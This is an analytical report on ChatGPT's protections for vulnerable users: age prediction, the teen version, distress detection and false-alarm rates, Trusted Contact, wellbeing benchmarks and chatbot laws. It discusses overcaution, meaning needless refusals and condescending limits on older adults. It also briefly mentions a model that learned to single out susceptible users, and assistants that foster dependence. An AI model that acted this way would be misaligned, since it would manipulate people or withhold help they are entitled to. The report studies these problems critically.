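| Trusted Contact | Adults who sign up | OpenAI may alert a friend or relative |
| Limits on companionship | Everyone, with stricter limits for teenagers | The model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships |

### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). According to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*, the prediction draws on the user's stated age, the age of the account, how the person uses the account and at what times of day.

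Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users whom its system classifies as under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that this version should avoid romantic language, avoid fostering emotional dependence, and never suggest that it is conscious or can feel. The teen version also reminds users to take breaks. Parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in a limited set of high-risk situations.

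The system can mistake adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a prediction can change over time, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teen one. OpenAI then emails the person to ask them to verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification service. An older newcomer who has learned to distrust emails asking for proof of identity may well ignore the message. A teenager whom the system classifies as an adult loses the protections and has little reason to correct the mistake.

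Age prediction also affects adults whom the system classifies correctly. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says that the system allows the company to "treat adults like adults", and the press report on the rollout presumed that it was a step toward allowing adult content. A company that is more confident it can identify children can relax its rules for everyone else. A measure that protects teenagers could therefore leave an isolated 45-year-old with fewer limits than before.

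The best outside evidence on the teen version is unfavourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests run before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children and technology. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new version. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

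Its most worrying result is that no parental alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour. Fowler writes for the institute, so this is a fuller account of the same tests.

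If the 12 accounts had independent chances of producing an alert, getting no alerts would suggest that the system catches fewer than about 22% of such cases. But the accounts weren't independent, because they were all new. The system might need a longer history before it alerts anyone, or a fault might affect new accounts in particular. Either problem would still matter, because a teenager in trouble can also open a new account.

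### OpenAI's estimates of distress

Distress is harder to identify than age because it comes and goes and few people declare it. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It covers signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, and emotional reliance, meaning an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

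| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers, real conversations | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test, share of acceptable answers | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

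ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The weekly share of users who show signs of emotional reliance is 0.15%. The yearly share is somewhere between 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, and 7.8%, if they are different people each week. The company would need to follow accounts over time to find the true figure.

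The improvements differ depending on who judged the answers. The figures for real conversations and automated tests compare the October 2025 GPT-5 update with the August version. The clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o, using more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations. This different baseline could explain part of the gap between their results and the others.

Another part could come from the grading. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, then used them both to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained on a set of rules can improve faster at following those rules than at satisfying a psychiatrist. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8% of answers, a reduction of 89%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 39%.

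The clinicians also sometimes disagreed with one another. Two of them reached the same verdict on an answer 71–77% of the time. This is moderate agreement, since two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if half of the answers were undesirable. The disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the quality of such answers, because there is often no settled view of what a good one would be.

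These figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to its users. Even so, an 80% fall in bad answers is large compared with any likely change in the user population. The number of conversations showing emotional reliance would have to grow fivefold to bring the number of bad answers back to its old level.

### How many flags are wrong

OpenAI warns that its estimates are uncertain because the conditions are so rare. The arithmetic is the same as in screening for a rare disease. Suppose that 0.15% of users have a condition and that a detector catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

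| | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

The detector flags 11,335 people, and 9,985 of those flags are wrong, or about 88%. In general, if $p$ is the share of users with the condition, $d$ the share of them the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other users it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + d\,p}$$

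The detector wrongly flags only 1% of unaffected people, but there are 666 of them for every person with the condition. The company would have to cut that rate to about 0.135% for even half of the flags to be correct, assuming the detector still catches 90% of cases.

A change in who the users are can also make a detector's flags more or less reliable, even if the detector itself stays the same. If 1.5% of users had the condition, the same detector would be wrong in about 42% of its flags. Flags are more reliable in age prediction because teenagers are far more common than people in crisis. If 10% of accounts belonged to teenagers, a detector with the same error rates would flag 9,000 adults by mistake for every 90,000 teenagers it found, so only 9% of its flags would be wrong.

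False alarms also distort estimates of how common a condition is. Anyone who counted the flags in the table would conclude that 1.13% of users had the condition, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI's 0.15% must therefore come from a more accurate detector than this one, or from a method that corrects for the detector's mistakes. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.05%, if a detector flagged 0.15% of users and caught 90% of real cases, the true share would be about 0.11%.

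A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more people, so OpenAI accepts some false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT has also sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

### What happens after a flag

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens when a system flags a conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (September 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason for longer before they answer. If the detector is wrong, someone who was only quoting a sad song waits a few extra seconds. Because the delay is so short, nine false alarms for every real case may be reasonable.

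Alerting another person requires much more certainty. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message giving the general reason for concern but no part of the conversation.

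Human review makes false alerts rarer but limits how many cases the system can handle. If 10 million people, about 1% of weekly users, signed up and OpenAI used the detector from the example, reviewers would receive about 113,000 flags a week, of which 100,000 would be wrong. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so the detector it uses must be far more selective and probably misses more people as a result. However, people who sign up may be at higher risk than the average user, which would make more of the flags correct.

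Trusted Contact respects people's choices, but it is least useful to those who have nobody to nominate. It also covers only self-harm, so it wouldn't send an alert about a man who has stopped seeing his friends because he prefers ChatGPT, or about someone who has become convinced that a neighbour is spying on them. The survey of people prone to delusional thinking found that they are also more likely to hide their AI use from family, which makes them less likely to sign up.

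Break reminders can depend on time alone, so the assistant doesn't have to detect which users need them. They interrupt a programmer on a long task as well as a lonely person up late, but dismissing one takes little effort. It is less clear whether they help. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, people who used it for longer ended up more dependent, but the trial couldn't show that the extra time was the cause. If loneliness leads to long sessions, a reminder might shorten the sessions without relieving the loneliness. OpenAI could test whether reminders help by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its heavy users and asking both halves about loneliness and dependence some months later.

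Danger may build up over several conversations, none of which is alarming alone. *Helping people when they need it most* mentioned research on users who express suicidal intent in one chat and then start another. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. This should reduce missed cases, but it requires the company to keep and connect sensitive information about users. Users who know that may stop confiding in the assistant or move to a service with no safeguards.

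### Measures of wellbeing in newer tests

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025, and has extended those tests in the system cards for later models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company now runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those settings. This matters particularly for newcomers, who are less likely to know about other settings.

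GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor on all the difficult tests drawn from real conversations. It also improved in all six areas of the tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance, although the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The two sets of results aren't comparable, because OpenAI ran the general tests on the model without its surrounding safeguards and the teen tests with the teen protections switched on. The teen tests therefore measure how well the protections work for teenagers whom the system has already recognised.

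The Astra report's section on model safety gives separate results for only one group of users, teenagers. The October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again has a section on users under 18. It also includes tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers on mental health, and results on MentalHealthBench, a set of test conversations that OpenAI published in September 2026.

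OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark. Earlier tests mostly covered emergencies, but this one also includes everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. These situations are closer to how emotional dependence starts, since it seldom begins in a crisis.

Companies' results are hard to compare because each company writes its own rules and chooses its own difficult cases. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem in August 2026 by giving the same kinds of test to 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. It ran more than 50,000 conversations in which simulated users showed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored 14 kinds of behaviour.

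Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up less directly, such as in role-play or creative writing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their assistants about mental health, which should make the simulated users more realistic than those in the customer-service studies. But the evaluation concentrates on acute crises, so a model could score well while slowly encouraging a lonely person to depend on it.

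*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, covers more of ordinary life and lets readers filter the results by the user's age. The researchers tested ten models on 809 kinds of behaviour in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They commonly did well at emotional support and poorly at supporting users' own learning, a weakness relevant to overreliance.

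The ranking of the models changed with the age of the simulated user, so the safest assistant for a teenager may not be the safest for a 70-year-old. The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because the totals work out at six conversations for each model and behaviour, which leaves very few for any one age group. Most human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is good enough for broad comparisons.

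### Older adults and the cost of a crude category

By the same arithmetic, a separate version of an assistant for older people would be a poor protection, even if teenagers get one. About 11% of American chatbot users are 65 or over. Suppose, generously, that 4% of them are at risk of some failure, compared with 2% of younger users. A special version for older people would then restrict 110,000 of every million users, including 105,600 who aren't at risk. It would reach 4,400 of the 22,200 who are, or about a fifth.

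Restrictions on children are easier to justify than restrictions on older adults, because most societies already limit what children can do and expect parents to step in. A 74-year-old retired nurse who asks about drug doses may know more than the person who wrote the safeguard. If the assistant simplifies its answer or tells her to ask a relative, it insults her and withholds help she can use, and she may turn to a worse source. Signs in the conversation, such as confusion about whether the assistant is a real woman, are better grounds for extra care than a user's age.

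Even well-targeted caution can take away useful help. Someone who mentions feeling low while asking how to word a job application probably wants help with the application, and a list of helplines instead would neither comfort them nor help them write it. Better models can reduce this trade-off. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. But those tests average over all users, so they can't show whether needless refusals are more common among people who write in a second language or mention an illness.

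Optional settings avoid much of the condescension. For example, an older person could choose to have the assistant ask more questions before it gives medical advice. But people who don't recognise their own decline won't choose such a setting, and newcomers may never find it. A company can reduce both problems by improving the default for everyone. An assistant that always asks what other medicines someone takes can protect an older man who takes blood pressure tablets without knowing his age.

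### Laws and whom they protect

Laws on chatbots differ mainly in which users they name and how much they expect companies to find out about them.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | People vulnerable through age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | A ban on exploiting that vulnerability in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
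| New York's law on AI companions | All users | A procedure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | All users of companion chatbots, with more for known minors | A procedure for suicidal thoughts. For minors, a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material | In force since January 2026 |
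| China's rules on human-like AI services | All users, with more for minors and older people | Detection of distress and dependence, and emergency contacts | Draft published December 2025 |

The European ban has the widest list of vulnerable groups but sets a high threshold. A system has to exploit the vulnerability, materially distort the person's behaviour, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary mistaken answer to an elderly person would not be exploitation. The distortion doesn't have to be intended, which could matter for a model that has learned from user ratings to single out susceptible people, as one model did when trained on feedback from simulated users.

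The American laws rely more on specific duties, which are easier to check. These duties mostly concern suicide, self-harm and the protection of minors. The laws apply to companion chatbots, but California defines these by whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general assistant could qualify.

The Californian law requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Minors must get the disclosure regardless, but adults with a cognitive impairment have no such guarantee. The man who died on his way to meet "Big sis Billie" had cognitive decline after a stroke, and he may have believed things that a reasonable person would have doubted.

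China's draft is the only one of the four with duties specifically for older people. It would require providers to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and to notify that contact if the user's life, health or property were in danger. It would also ban services that imitate an older user's relatives. Such a service could comfort a widow or make her easy to defraud. For all users, the draft calls for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over when a user explicitly mentions suicide. Final rules can differ from drafts, so these provisions are better evidence of what the regulator wanted than of what providers must do now.

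Adults who are isolated, ill or new to AI therefore have uneven protection. The European ban does not include isolation among its grounds, although it may cover an isolated person who is also disabled or very poor. Some illnesses count as disabilities, but a month of severe distress after a divorce may not. The American rules on suicidal thoughts cover adults in only one kind of crisis. None of these rules treats inexperience with AI as a vulnerability, even though newcomers may be at the highest risk of overreliance.

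None of the four requires a company to publish how often its assistant fails for different groups of users. California will require annual reports from July 2027, including how many times a company referred users to crisis services. That number would rise with the number of users even if the service became safer, and it wouldn't show who received the referrals. The EU AI Act comes closer in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The instructions for these systems must, where appropriate, describe how well the systems perform for the groups they are meant for. General-purpose chatbots don't usually count as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules.

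If companies were required to report results by group, they could ask a random sample of users to fill in a short questionnaire and let the company score their conversations, rather than guess who is lonely or ill. If 10% of users were isolated, a sample of 5,000 would include about 500 of them, enough to measure common failures. People who agree may be less private than those who refuse, so the results would still miss some of the users most likely to hide how much they depend on an assistant.
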